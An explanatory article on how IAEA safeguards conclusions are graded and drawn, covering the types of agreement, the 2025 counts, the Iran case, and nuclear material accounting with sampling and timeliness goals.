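# IAEA safeguards conclusions as graded findings of nuclear compliance, and whether they suit AI agreements

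## What does the IAEA check, and who receives its findings?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation whose Statute entered into force in 1957. Article II, reprinted in *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026), gives the Agency two jobs: to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy, and to ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for military purposes. The second job has grown into safeguards, the measures the Agency uses to verify that states do not use nuclear material and facilities for weapons. Each year its staff report what they can conclude about every state under safeguards. These safeguards conclusions differ in strength. The broadest covers all nuclear material in a state, a narrower one covers only the material the state declared, and for some states or stocks the staff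 report that they can draw no conclusion.

The IAEA's safeguards operation is fairly small for its reach. In 2025 the Agency applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out almost 3,000 field verification activities at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, according to the Egyptian news outlet Sada El-Balad. The IAEA's 2024 brochure *Serving Nuclear Non-Proliferation* lists 848 safeguards staff, including a core of about 275 inspectors, and a regular safeguards budget of €162 million for 2023.

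### The treaty and the agreements

Most of the IAEA's safeguards work follows from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. The treaty defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, namely China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state. The *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) sets out the bargain between the two groups. The non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. In exchange, they keep the right to develop nuclear energy and to trade in nuclear equipment and know-how. The nuclear-weapon states promise not to pass weapons to anyone or help others build them, and all parties promise to negotiate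 in good faith towards disarmament. No party may export nuclear material to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards will apply to that material.

The NPT names the IAEA as its inspectorate, but the IAEA is not a party to the treaty. The Agency's rights in each country come from that country's safeguards agreement with it, and these agreements vary widely.

The NPT requires non-nuclear-weapon states to have a comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA), and 182 states had one in force in 2025. A CSA applies safeguards to all nuclear material (uranium, plutonium and thorium) in the state's peaceful activities, on its territory or under its control anywhere. It does not cover a hospital's radioactive source that contains none of the three. The state reports how much material it has and where, and supplies the design of each facility that holds or will hold any. At the end of 2025, three non-nuclear-weapon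 states in the NPT still had no CSA in force. Guinea and Somalia have since brought theirs into force, which leaves one state without a CSA in force.

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT and have item-specific agreements instead. These cover only the material, facilities and equipment that each agreement lists, often goods that a foreign supplier sold on condition of peaceful use. The IAEA does not check unlisted reactors in the same country.

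The five nuclear-weapon states have voluntary-offer agreements. Each state offers some or all of its civilian facilities, the Agency selects a few to inspect, and the state may withdraw material from safeguards under the agreement's terms. These agreements can't show that a state has no weapons programme, since all five openly have one.

Two kinds of protocol modify these agreements. An additional protocol (AP) gives the Agency more information and wider access. The Board of Governors, the Agency's governing body, approved the model text in 1997. Under a CSA alone, the state's reports centre on nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. With an AP in force, the state also reports on its uranium mines, its nuclear waste, its fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material, and its manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Inspectors may visit any building on a nuclear site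 at short notice. They may also take environmental samples outside the locations the state declared, by swiping dust that laboratories then search for traces of uranium or plutonium. APs are voluntary, but a state with a CSA that concludes one must accept the whole text, while other states may choose which measures to accept. Of the 182 states with a CSA, 138 also had an AP in force in 2025.

A small quantities protocol (SQP), by contrast, suspends most safeguards procedures for states with little or no nuclear material, so that neither the state nor the IAEA spends effort on inspections with almost nothing to check. The IAEA standardised the text in 1974. In 2005 its Board decided that this text was a weakness in the safeguards system and approved a stricter one, but each state had to agree to the change. In a report to its 2025 General Conference, the IAEA says it cannot draw a conclusion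 for states that keep the old text, because that text limits its verification work and twenty years have passed since the Board's decision. The number of these states fell from 31 in 2020 to 11 at the end of 2025. A state can also rescind its protocol if its nuclear plans outgrow it, as Saudi Arabia did in 2024.

### Correctness and completeness

In safeguards terms, a state's declaration is correct if it contains nothing false and complete if it leaves nothing out. A declaration would be incorrect if a store held less plutonium than the books record, and incomplete if it omitted an enrichment plant.

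Checking correctness is a lot like auditing a bank, a comparison the IAEA's brochure uses. Inspectors compare a facility's records with what the state reported to the IAEA, then measure or count the material to make sure it is there. Completeness is harder to check because inspectors have no records to start from. They have to look for signs of undeclared material or activities in a country that is mostly closed to them.

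The IAEA had a duty to look for omissions from states' declarations before it had the means to do so. The standard text for CSAs, which the Board approved in 1971, gives the Agency the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to all of a state's peaceful nuclear material. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024), in *A Four-Dimensional Picture of Nuclear Safeguards and Safeguards Culture*, divide this obligation into two tasks, ensuring that safeguards cover all the material and verifying that the covered material is not used for weapons. In 1971 the Agency had tools and experience only for the second task. It checked only the material and facilities that each state listed, and continued to do so until Iraq's hidden programme was discovered in 1991.

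A country that declines an additional protocol must still declare all its nuclear material under its comprehensive safeguards agreement, and the IAEA may still use satellite images and some environmental sampling to look for gaps. But without the protocol, the IAEA lacks enough information and access to judge with confidence whether the declaration is complete. Governments that favour the protocol make this argument. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c): Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, calls additional protocols indispensable for credible assurance that a state has no undeclared material or activities.

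Bytchkov and Carlson list three technical objectives that now guide inspections under a CSA. Inspectors verify that the state can account for its declared material, look for undeclared production or processing at declared facilities, and look for undeclared material and activities in the country as a whole. The second objective is easy to overlook, but a declared reactor with every fuel rod in place can still be used to irradiate undeclared uranium. The state's declaration would then be incomplete, and because inspectors visit the reactor regularly, they are much more likely to discover this there than at a site they don't know about.

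### Diversion and the significant quantity

Diversion is the removal of nuclear material from declared peaceful use, either for weapons or for unknown purposes. Including unknown purposes matters because an inspector can establish that 10 kilograms of plutonium are missing from a store, but can seldom establish their intended use. If the definition required proof of a weapons purpose, the Agency could rarely report a diversion in time for anyone to respond.

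The meaning of "diversion" is not fully settled. In older practice it meant an undeclared withdrawal of safeguarded material from a facility. Bytchkov and Carlson argue that, when the CSA is read together with the NPT, diversion has to mean the whole process of acquiring a weapon, whether with declared material, undeclared material or both. Because the term is ambiguous, they prefer to say that inspectors verify whether declared material is "adequately accounted for", meaning that no serious anomaly points to an undeclared withdrawal. Their wording has the advantage of describing what accountants and inspectors can observe.

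Since no measurement is perfect, inspectors also need to know how large a loss they must be able to detect. For this the Agency uses the significant quantity, which is the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive device cannot be ruled out. Moore (2025) quotes the current values in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*.

| Material | One significant quantity |
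|---|---|
| Plutonium (less than 80% plutonium-238) | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Low-enriched uranium (less than 20% uranium-235) | 75 kg of uranium-235 |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes |
| Depleted uranium | 20 tonnes |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

For enriched uranium, the figures count only the weight of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. One significant quantity is therefore about 42 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, or 1,500 kilograms of reactor fuel enriched to 5%. The threshold for low-enriched uranium is higher because a state would have to enrich it further before using it in a weapon.

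Moore warns that a significant quantity is often misread as a critical mass, or as the minimum from which anyone could build a bomb. It differs from a critical mass because it allows for the material that a bomb-maker would lose in conversion and machining. The US Department of Energy, working from different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If 4 kilograms is enough for a weapon, a state could in principle remove that much without crossing the threshold inspectors plan around, which Moore calls an arguable hole in the system.

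Moore also explains why the figure has not changed. The significant quantity helps to determine how often inspectors visit, and he estimates that halving the value for plutonium would require inspections about twice as often, at an agency that is chronically short of money. That estimate is rough, because the schedule also depends on conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn diverted material into a form usable in a weapon. But he is probably right that cost, as well as physics, keeps the values from changing. The Agency aims not to lose track of even one significant quantity, a tiny fraction of the 235,939 it had under safeguards at the end of 2023.

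### The Secretariat, the Board and the Security Council

The IAEA's inspectors and analysts belong to its Secretariat, the permanent staff under a Director General, currently Rafael Grossi. The Secretariat gathers and evaluates the evidence and draws the safeguards conclusions, but the inspectors do not decide what their findings mean in law.

The Board of Governors has representatives from 35 member states. It supervises the Secretariat and judges whether a state has complied with its safeguards agreement. Article XII.C of the Statute governs that judgement, and the Board reports a finding of non-compliance to the United Nations Security Council. The Council can demand action, impose sanctions or do nothing. The IAEA itself cannot force a state to give inspectors access.

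All of these bodies were involved in the case of Iran in June 2026. On 4 June the Director General issued the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report on Iran addressed to the Board and, in parallel, to the Security Council. The Board met from 8 to 12 June, and France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States put a resolution before it. In their joint speech, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), they reminded members that the Board had itself made a determination about Iran's failures a year earlier. On both occasions the Secretariat supplied the facts and governments decided how to characterize them.

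This division protects the inspectors to some degree, since they can report an anomaly without accusing anyone of a crime. Safeguards conclusions and findings of non-compliance therefore come from different people using different procedures, and one can exist without the other.

### The yearly report

The Secretariat reports its conclusions to the Board in the Safeguards Implementation Report (SIR), which covers one calendar year. For each state, it identifies the plausible ways that state could obtain material for a weapon and plans the year's activities around them. Most of its information comes from the state's own declarations. The rest comes from inspections and other safeguards work, from open sources such as satellite images and scientific papers, and, for a very small share, from other governments that volunteer it. Analysts check all this for consistency and raise any discrepancy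 with the state. According to the IAEA's brochure, the Secretariat can draw a conclusion only if it has carried out enough activities, evaluated all the information it has, addressed the anomalies and questions that arose, and assessed whether anything unresolved amounts to a safeguards concern.

The Board considers the report at its June meeting, when an event from January of the previous year is about seventeen months old. This delay is one reason the Director General reports separately on urgent cases, such as Iran, during the year.

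The full SIR is restricted. The public normally sees only its opening part, which contains the Safeguards Statement, with the findings and conclusions for each type of agreement, and a Background and Summary. The Board decides whether to publish these texts. Australia's representative asks for their release in *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026), and the Agency has since put the Statement and Background on its website.

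The public pages are quite specific about countries in open dispute with the Agency. The blog post *IAEA's Report for 2024 on Safeguards in Iran* (2025) summarizes the material on Iran in the Background for 2024, including two Board resolutions from that year. For other countries, outside readers learn little beyond the conclusion and the kind of agreement it is based on.

Bytchkov and Carlson report that the Secretariat does not share its safeguards approach for a given state, or its annual plan, with that state or with other members. Under the system of the 1990s, a national regulator could read the same checklist of inspection activities that the inspectors used, and member states could argue with the Agency about whether it was adequate. Some states now complain of a lack of transparency. The Secretariat has an obvious reason for this secrecy, since a government that knew which paths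 to a weapon the inspectors were watching would also know which ones were unwatched. As a result, governments, including those on the Board, have to take much of each conclusion on trust.

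## What conclusions can the IAEA reach about a country?

Each year, the Secretariat uses one of a few standard sentences to state its conclusion for almost every state under safeguards. The choice of sentence depends on the agreements the state has in force and on what that year's evaluation found. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) gives the full wording, and *Drawing safeguards conclusions*, a page on the Agency's website, sets out the conditions for each sentence.

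The Secretariat can make up to three findings about a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, one for each of the inspectors' technical objectives. The findings are that there is no indication of diversion of declared material, no indication of undeclared production or processing at declared facilities, and no indication of undeclared material or activities in the country as a whole. The broader conclusion requires all three findings, an Additional Protocol in force, and a completed evaluation. The declared-material conclusion requires only the first two findings. The Secretariat states its conclusions separately for states with item-specific or voluntary-offer agreements.

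| Conclusion | Agreement in force | "No indication" of | States in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" (broader conclusion) | CSA and AP | Diversion of declared material; undeclared production or processing at declared facilities; undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state | 75 |
| "Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" | CSA and AP | Diversion of declared material; undeclared production or processing at declared facilities (evaluation of undeclared material and activities unfinished) | 63 |
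| "Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" | CSA without AP | Diversion of declared material; undeclared production or processing at declared facilities | 32 |
| Declared-material conclusion for some facilities, no conclusion for unverified material at others | CSA without AP (Iran) | The same as in the row above, but only at facilities that the attacks of June 2025 did not affect | 1 |
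| No conclusion | CSA with an SQP on the original text | No finding | 11 |
| Safeguarded "nuclear material, facilities or other items" remained in peaceful activities | Item-specific agreement | Diversion of safeguarded material; misuse of safeguarded facilities or items | 3 |
| Safeguarded material "in selected facilities" remained in peaceful activities, or the state withdrew it as its agreement allows | Voluntary-offer agreement and AP | Undeclared withdrawal of material from safeguards | 5 |
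| **Total** | | | **190** |

The counts for 2025 come from Sada El-Balad's account of the Agency's release. The EU's speech to the Board, on the EEAS website, also lists 75 broader conclusions and 63 states whose evaluation is unfinished.

The categories add up to 189 states without Iran and 190 with it. Iran has a CSA but no AP in force, and it belongs neither with the 32 states that received the full declared-material conclusion nor with the 11 that received none, because the Secretariat split its finding. Counting Iran also explains why the Agency reports 179 states with a conclusion, when only 178 are in the five categories with an undivided conclusion. The CSA figures fit as well. Of the 182 states with a CSA, 138 also had an AP, and the remaining 44 are the 32, the 11 and Iran.

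Sada El-Balad's press account names only India and Pakistan as states with item-specific agreements, but the IAEA also listed Israel for 2024, and the total adds up only if all three are included.

The three NPT states that had no CSA in force at the end of 2025 are not among the 190, and the Agency drew no conclusion for them. North Korea is also excluded, because the Agency does not apply safeguards there.

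A "state" in these counts is sometimes only part of a state. The broader conclusion for the Netherlands in 2023 covered the European part of the kingdom but not its Caribbean islands, which have a separate CSA and no AP. New Zealand's conclusion left out the Cook Islands and Niue. The Secretariat also drew the broader conclusion for Taiwan, which it mentions in a footnote and does not count as a state. The conclusion for the nuclear-weapon states covers far less. For 2024, it concerned ten selected facilities across all five countries, according to a table by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA).

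### How the wording developed

The IAEA has regularly published a Safeguards Statement since 1979. *IAEA Safeguards: Reaching Safeguards Conclusions*, a paper by Mark Hibbs, Vladimir Kuchinov and two co-authors for a Russian–US expert dialogue, traces the statement's wording and describes the early versions as simple. In them, the Secretariat reported that no material under safeguards had been diverted, or that all of it had been accounted for, without distinguishing between types of agreement.

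Some early statements also attached a reservation to a clean result. The Secretariat explained that its level of assurance for a given installation or state depended on the type of agreement, how well the state and the plant operators cooperated, and the staff and equipment the Agency had available.

The discovery of Iraq's undeclared programme in 1991 showed how little those statements covered. Hibbs and colleagues stress that it raised questions about completeness, not about the safeguards on declared material and facilities. In February 1992 the Board confirmed that the Agency must give assurance about both the correctness and the completeness of declarations under a CSA.

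The Statement for 1991, published that June, was more guarded. The Secretariat reported that it had detected no event indicating the diversion of a significant quantity of material "placed under Agency safeguards". It added that, because of limits on its information and on safeguards practice at the time, "non-compliance with agreements could occur without detection", particularly at undeclared facilities. The current standard sentences contain no such warning, although the Agency now explains in the Background the limits for states without an AP.

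From 1992 to 1998 the Secretariat kept its conclusions about declared material separate from its difficulties in verifying completeness, especially in Iraq and North Korea. Meanwhile it was developing the measures that became the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. The first results from additional protocols appeared in the report for 1999, which the Agency issued in May 2000. The Secretariat reported no indication of diversion or of undeclared material and activities for two states. In the same report it first used the term "broader conclusion" and stated that it had to reach its conclusion about declared material before it could draw the broader one.

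The Statement has given a separate conclusion for each type of agreement since the report for 2003. Before then, readers could not tell from it that "safeguarded material" meant almost everything nuclear in one country and a few listed reactors in another.

The Agency has since kept adjusting the wording of these conclusions. In *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (IAEA, 2020), the broader conclusion rested on two findings: no diversion of declared material, and no undeclared material or activities. By the Statement for 2023, the Secretariat had added the finding about undeclared production or processing at declared facilities. This was not a new task for inspectors, since the Director General had already listed it as an objective in a 2013 report. But the addition changed the basis for the declared-material conclusion, which in 2019 was only the absence of diversion.

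The Secretariat also changed its wording for nuclear-weapon states, from no indication of "diversion" in 2019 to no indication of "undeclared withdrawal from safeguards" by 2023. The newer phrase is more accurate because these states are free to withdraw material from safeguards, so the Agency can usefully check only whether they withdrew any without declaring it.

### Scope and confidence

The conclusions differ in how much they cover. The Secretariat does not attach a probability to any of them, so the broader conclusion does not mean "almost certain", nor does the declared-material conclusion mean "fairly likely".

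A little probability theory shows why the two ideas come apart. Let D stand for the claim that declared material and declared facilities stayed in peaceful use, and U for the claim that the state has no undeclared material or activities. The declared-material conclusion amounts to D, and the broader conclusion to D and U together. Whatever the evidence,

P(D and U) ≤ P(D).

If, for example, an analyst is 95% sure of D and 90% sure of U, and the two are independent, she should be about 86% sure of the broader conclusion. For any one country, the broader conclusion is always at least as likely to be wrong as the narrower one.

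The Agency usually knows more about states with the broader conclusion, because their Additional Protocols give it extra information and access. A comparison between two countries could therefore favour either one, and readers cannot tell which from the published sentences.

In practice the two claims are linked. Once a state has the broader conclusion, the Agency can move it to integrated safeguards, a combination of CSA and AP measures that usually means fewer or less intensive checks at declared facilities. By JAEA's count, 71 of the 75 states with the broader conclusion were under this arrangement in 2024. The premise, as Hibbs and colleagues explain, is that declared material is less of a worry in a country that seems to have no hidden plant for turning it into weapons material. That is sensible, but if the Secretariat has missed a hidden plant, it is also inspecting the declared fuel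 less than it should.

Part of the safeguards system is quantified. Before 1991 the Agency linked its conclusions to the significant quantity, the time within which inspectors should detect a diversion, the probability of detecting it and the probability of a false alarm. Its criteria for declared facilities still express performance as a probability of detection within a set period. Hibbs and colleagues could point to no comparable published measure for undeclared material and activities, and they asked the Agency to explain how it judges its performance there. They also note that a 2002 IAEA document describes all safeguards conclusions as subject to uncertainty, and they suggest repeating this in the yearly reports. The addition would take one sentence, and without it a first-time reader could easily take "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" as a statement of fact.

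In the Statement, the Secretariat reports that it found "no indication" of a breach and "on this basis" draws a conclusion about where the material was. How well the finding supports that conclusion depends on how likely the Agency was to notice a breach if there had been one. Finding nothing after wide access and years of sampling is good evidence, but if inspectors can visit only a few buildings, finding nothing is weak evidence about the rest of the country. That is why the conclusion for such a country covers only declared material.

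Deciding what counts as an "indication" also takes judgement. An anomaly blocks a conclusion only if the Secretariat judges that it would give rise to a safeguards concern. A country can therefore receive a clean conclusion after a year of bookkeeping errors and queries, provided that the Secretariat was satisfied with how they were resolved.

Each conclusion covers one past calendar year and is not a forecast or an assessment of motive. When the Agency explained its method to member states in 2014, it emphasised that it analyses how a state could technically acquire weapons material, without judging whether the state intends to.

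### Is it a ladder?

Governments often treat the conclusions as a ranking. Gulf News' *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* calls the broader conclusion the "highest level of assurance" in the safeguards system. In the article, the head of the Emirati nuclear regulator presents the country's fourth consecutive broader conclusion as evidence of its transparency.

For states with a CSA, the conclusions are partly like a ladder. The broader conclusion includes the declared-material conclusion and adds to it, so the Secretariat has to establish the narrower one to reach it. States can also move in both directions. Morocco received the broader conclusion for the first time for 2024. In 2019 the Secretariat was unable to repeat it for one state that had held it before. The summary in that year's report does not name the state, but Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official,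 identifies it as Libya in a note on his copy. Libya still had only the declared-material conclusion in 2023.

A single scale doesn't suit countries with other kinds of safeguards agreement. India and all five nuclear-weapon states have an additional protocol, but none of them can receive the broader conclusion because none has a comprehensive safeguards agreement. However well India cooperates, the Secretariat will draw a conclusion only about its listed reactors and other safeguarded items, so it makes no sense to rank India above or below Morocco.

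Even among states with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a lower conclusion is poor evidence of bad conduct, because a state without an additional protocol cannot receive a conclusion that goes beyond its declared material. If the IAEA found a sign of undeclared activity in such a state, it would have to reflect this in its Safeguards Statement, but it cannot draw a broader conclusion from finding no signs.

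For states with an AP, the declared-material conclusion means that the evaluation is unfinished. The 62 states in this position in 2023 included Benin, Mexico, Thailand and Vanuatu as well as Iraq and Libya. Ukraine was also among them, and it did not receive the broader conclusion for 2025 either. According to the EEAS, conditions beyond Ukraine's control prevented the Agency from verifying some of the country's declared material, and the Agency found nothing that raised a proliferation concern. The war on its territory put Ukraine in the same category as countries that have simply not completed the process.

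States under serious suspicion can be in the same category as states under none. For 2023, the Secretariat drew the declared-material conclusion for all 45 states that had a CSA and no AP. These included Grenada, whose SQP was meant for countries with little or no nuclear material; Syria, where the Agency considered it very likely that a building destroyed in 2007 had been an undeclared reactor; and Iran, where it had unresolved questions about undeclared material. The conclusion was worded identically for all three. Only the Background disclosed that the Agency could not give assurance that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful.

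So the standard sentence is a poor guide to how worried the Agency is. The Background and the Director General's separate reports are much better guides, at least for the few countries they discuss in detail.

### Why no conclusion says "violated"

In its standard sentences, the Secretariat either draws a positive conclusion of a certain scope or says that it cannot draw one. It has no standard sentence for accusing a state of diverting material or of breaking another part of its agreement.

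This is because the Board decides on non-compliance, and because the conclusions concern nuclear material, while a safeguards agreement also requires a state to report, supply designs and admit inspectors. In 2023 Iran was not applying a rule on the early supply of design information, which the Agency considers a legal obligation, and it had withdrawn its acceptance of several experienced inspectors. The Agency reported both and still drew the declared-material conclusion.

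Hibbs and colleagues take a somewhat different view. They argue that the Agency's right and obligation to apply safeguards means it must draw conclusions about whether states comply with their agreements. This is a reasonable account of the conclusions' legal purpose, but their wording covers less than compliance, as Iran's case for 2025 shows. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate over undeclared material and locations constituted non-compliance, as it recalled in its resolution a year later. For the same calendar year, the Secretariat concluded that Iran's declared material at the unaffected facilities had remained in peaceful activities. These findings are consistent because the Board's concerned undeclared material and Iran's cooperation, while the Secretariat's concerned declared material that inspectors could still check.

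The Secretariat has no standard sentence for accusing a country of noncompliance, but it can be blunt in the rest of the report. The EEAS notes that in the report for 2025, the Secretariat treats the unverified highly enriched uranium in Iran as a matter of proliferation concern and of Iran's compliance with its agreement. This warns the Board but leaves the formal finding to it.

### How the counts changed

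The number of broader conclusions has grown slowly since the first two. It was 70 for 2018, 69 for 2019, 74 for 2023, and 75 for both 2024 and 2025.

| | 2019 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broader conclusion | 69 | 74 | 75 | 75 |
| Declared-material conclusion, with AP | 62 | 62 | 61 | 63 |
| Declared-material conclusion, without AP | 44 | 45 | 31 | 32 |
| Split finding (Iran) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
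| No conclusion, original SQP text | 0 | 0 | 15 | 11 |
| Item-specific | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Voluntary-offer | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **States under safeguards** | **183** | **189** | **190** | **190** |

The largest change in the table, the fall from 45 to 31 between 2023 and 2024, came from the Agency changing its own practice. In its Statement for 2023, the Agency announced that it would no longer be able to draw conclusions for states with the original SQP text, and it stopped doing so for 2024. JAEA's table lists 15 states that lost their conclusion, one with an AP and 14 without, and the 14 account for the whole fall. The drop does not mean that those states' behaviour had deteriorated, since their protocols had been in place for years.

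The differences between 2024 and 2025 are smaller, and nearly every state can be accounted for. Grenada, Kyrgyzstan, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia amended their SQPs in 2025, which reduced the group without a conclusion from 15 to 11. Kyrgyzstan already had an AP and Saint Vincent brought one into force that year, so these two would have raised the number of states with an AP and the declared-material conclusion from 61 to 63. Grenada and Zambia had no AP, so they would have raised the other declared-material group from 31 to 33, and removing Iran gives the reported 32. This reconstruction is an inference from the totals, but it fits all of them.

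The Agency's headline figure rose from 175 states with conclusions in 2024 to 179 in 2025. The increase matches the four amended SQPs, which belong to countries with little or no nuclear material. Iran counts as one state in both totals, even though the Secretariat could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material that included a large amount of highly enriched uranium.

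## How does the IAEA conclude that declared material was not diverted?

The IAEA relies on nuclear material accounting to conclude that a state diverted no declared material. Plant operators keep records of their uranium, plutonium and thorium, the state reports the figures to the IAEA, and inspectors check the records against the material itself. Seals and cameras help them monitor the material between visits. The IAEA has changed much else in safeguards since the 1990s, but its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) states that accounting and its verification in the field will remain at the core.

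### The books and the stocktaking

The IAEA uses the state's design information to divide each facility into material balance areas, such as a store or a processing line. In each area, the operator can measure all the material that enters or leaves and take stock of what is inside. The operator records each receipt, shipment and other change in a ledger, and the state reports these changes to the IAEA. The running total, called the book inventory, is the amount found at the last stocktaking plus everything that has come in since, minus everything that has gone out.

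Typically once a year, the operator takes a physical inventory by measuring or estimating all the material on hand. The state sends the IAEA a list of what the operator found and a report comparing the inventory with the accounting records. Inspectors visit during the inventory or soon after.

Inspectors first compare the plant's accounts with its operating records, and both with the state's reports, to work out how much material should be there. Staff at headquarters also match shipments with receipts, including those across borders, so a drum recorded as leaving one country should also be recorded as arriving in another.

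Inspectors then check the material by counting items, reading their identification numbers, weighing containers and measuring the radiation that comes through the container walls. They take small samples from some containers for chemical analysis in the Agency's laboratories, which is slower but more accurate. They also test the operator's own scales and instruments, because most of the figures in the accounts come from those.

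The IAEA's glossary lists ways a state might try to defeat these checks. It could overstate its shipments or its waste, replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrow material from another plant until the inspectors have left. It could also remove a little material at a time and let the loss pass for measurement error. Good record-keeping and counting detect the first few methods fairly well, but gradual removal is much harder to catch, and most of the debate about accounting concerns it.

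### Material unaccounted for

The difference between the book inventory and the physical inventory is called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is everything added, Y is everything removed, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 40, so its books show 110 kilograms. If the operator finds 109.2 kilograms at the end of the year, MUF is 0.8 kilograms. MUF is negative when the operator finds more than the books show.

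When the material consists of separate items, such as fuel assemblies or sealed drums, MUF should be exactly zero. Any other figure points to a mistake or possible diversion, and inspectors investigate it. In a plant that handles powder, liquid or gas, MUF is unlikely to be exactly zero, because every weighing and chemical analysis has some error and material sticks to pipes, filters and the insides of equipment. Operators call this residue hold-up and mostly estimate it with models, which are less accurate than ordinary measurements.

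Inspectors therefore have to compare MUF with its own standard error, σ(MUF). If the errors in the four totals are independent, their squares add up:

σ(MUF)² = σ(PB)² + σ(X)² + σ(Y)² + σ(PE)²

With standard errors of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5 kilograms, σ(MUF) is about 0.87 kilograms. The missing 0.8 kilograms is less than one standard error, and a plant that had diverted nothing would show a shortfall at least that large about 18% of the time. The shortfall is not evidence of diversion, but it doesn't rule out a small diversion.

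### How many items do inspectors measure?

Inspectors rarely have time to measure every item in a store, so they measure a random sample. The sample size they need depends on how large a loss they want to detect and with what probability.

Take a store with 400 containers of 2 kilograms of plutonium each. The loss that inspectors plan around is one significant quantity, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium, so someone who empties whole containers has to empty four. If inspectors measure n of the N containers, any one empty container escapes them with probability 1 − n/N, and all d empty containers escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β, the accepted chance of missing the diversion, and solving for n gives

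n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

| Chance of detection | β | Containers to measure (N = 400, d = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 | about 175 |
| 50% | 0.5 | about 64 |
| 20% | 0.8 | about 22 |

Raising the chance of finding an empty container from 20% to 90% takes eight times as many measurements. Even with a 20% chance per visit, inspectors who came every month and drew a fresh sample each time would have a 93% chance of finding one within a year, though they might find it too late to matter.

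Under the formula, stores also take more work to check when each container holds more material. If each of the 400 containers held 8 kilograms, a thief would need to empty only one, and inspectors would have to measure 360 of them for a 90% chance of finding the empty one.

A careful thief would take only some of the plutonium from any one container. Taking half the plutonium from eight containers also yields 8 kilograms. Inspectors would then need to measure only about 100 containers, but with an instrument that can tell a half-full container from a full one. Taking 20 grams from every container yields the same amount, and measuring any one container would reveal the theft if the instrument could reliably detect a 1% shortfall. Inspectors therefore combine quick checks on many items with precise measurements on a few. The glossary calls the three kinds of shortfall gross, partial and bias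 defects.

### How quickly must inspectors notice?

An annual stocktaking is too infrequent for the most dangerous material, since a state with plutonium metal could turn it into bomb parts within days. The Agency therefore estimates a conversion time for each kind of material, which is how long a state would need to turn it into finished metal components for a weapon. The estimates assume that the state has already built and tested the necessary workshops and finished the rest of the bomb. They exclude the time needed to move the material and assemble the weapon.

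The timeliness goals follow roughly from these estimates. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* (Lyman 2005) gives the goals that applied at the time, and the conversion times below come from the IAEA's glossary.

| Material | Conversion time | Goal for detecting the loss of one significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
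| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA bases its goal for how quickly to detect diversion on an estimate of how long a state would need to turn the material into weapon components, but for metal the goal allows more time than the estimate. A state could divert plutonium metal just after an inspection and have finished components about three weeks before the next one was due. The IAEA may also allow longer intervals between inspections in states under integrated safeguards.

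Inspectors meet the shorter goals by visiting between stocktakings. These visits are meant to catch an abrupt diversion, in which a state removes a significant quantity at once. A protracted diversion, in which it removes small amounts over many months, is more likely to show up in the annual balance, though it may go undetected.

### Seals, cameras and continuity of knowledge

After inspectors measure an item, they seal its container or point a camera at the storage area to avoid measuring it again. On the next visit, they check that any seal is intact and review any recordings. If they find no problems, the earlier measurement still holds. The Agency calls this unbroken record of where verified material is "continuity of knowledge".

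Seals save inspectors a lot of work. If 300 of the 400 containers in the example had intact seals, inspectors could draw their sample from the remaining 100, and about 44 measurements would give them the same 90% chance of finding at least one of four empty containers, though they would still have to check the seals. Seals also help at reactors, many of which now run for around 18 months without refuelling. While a reactor is closed, inspectors rely on a seal for the fuel in the core and verify the rest of the site. They check the core when the reactor is next opened.

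The method's weakness is that records cannot restore continuity once it is lost. Inspectors have to measure the material again, which they can do only if they have access to it, as the Agency has found with Iran's enriched uranium since June 2025.

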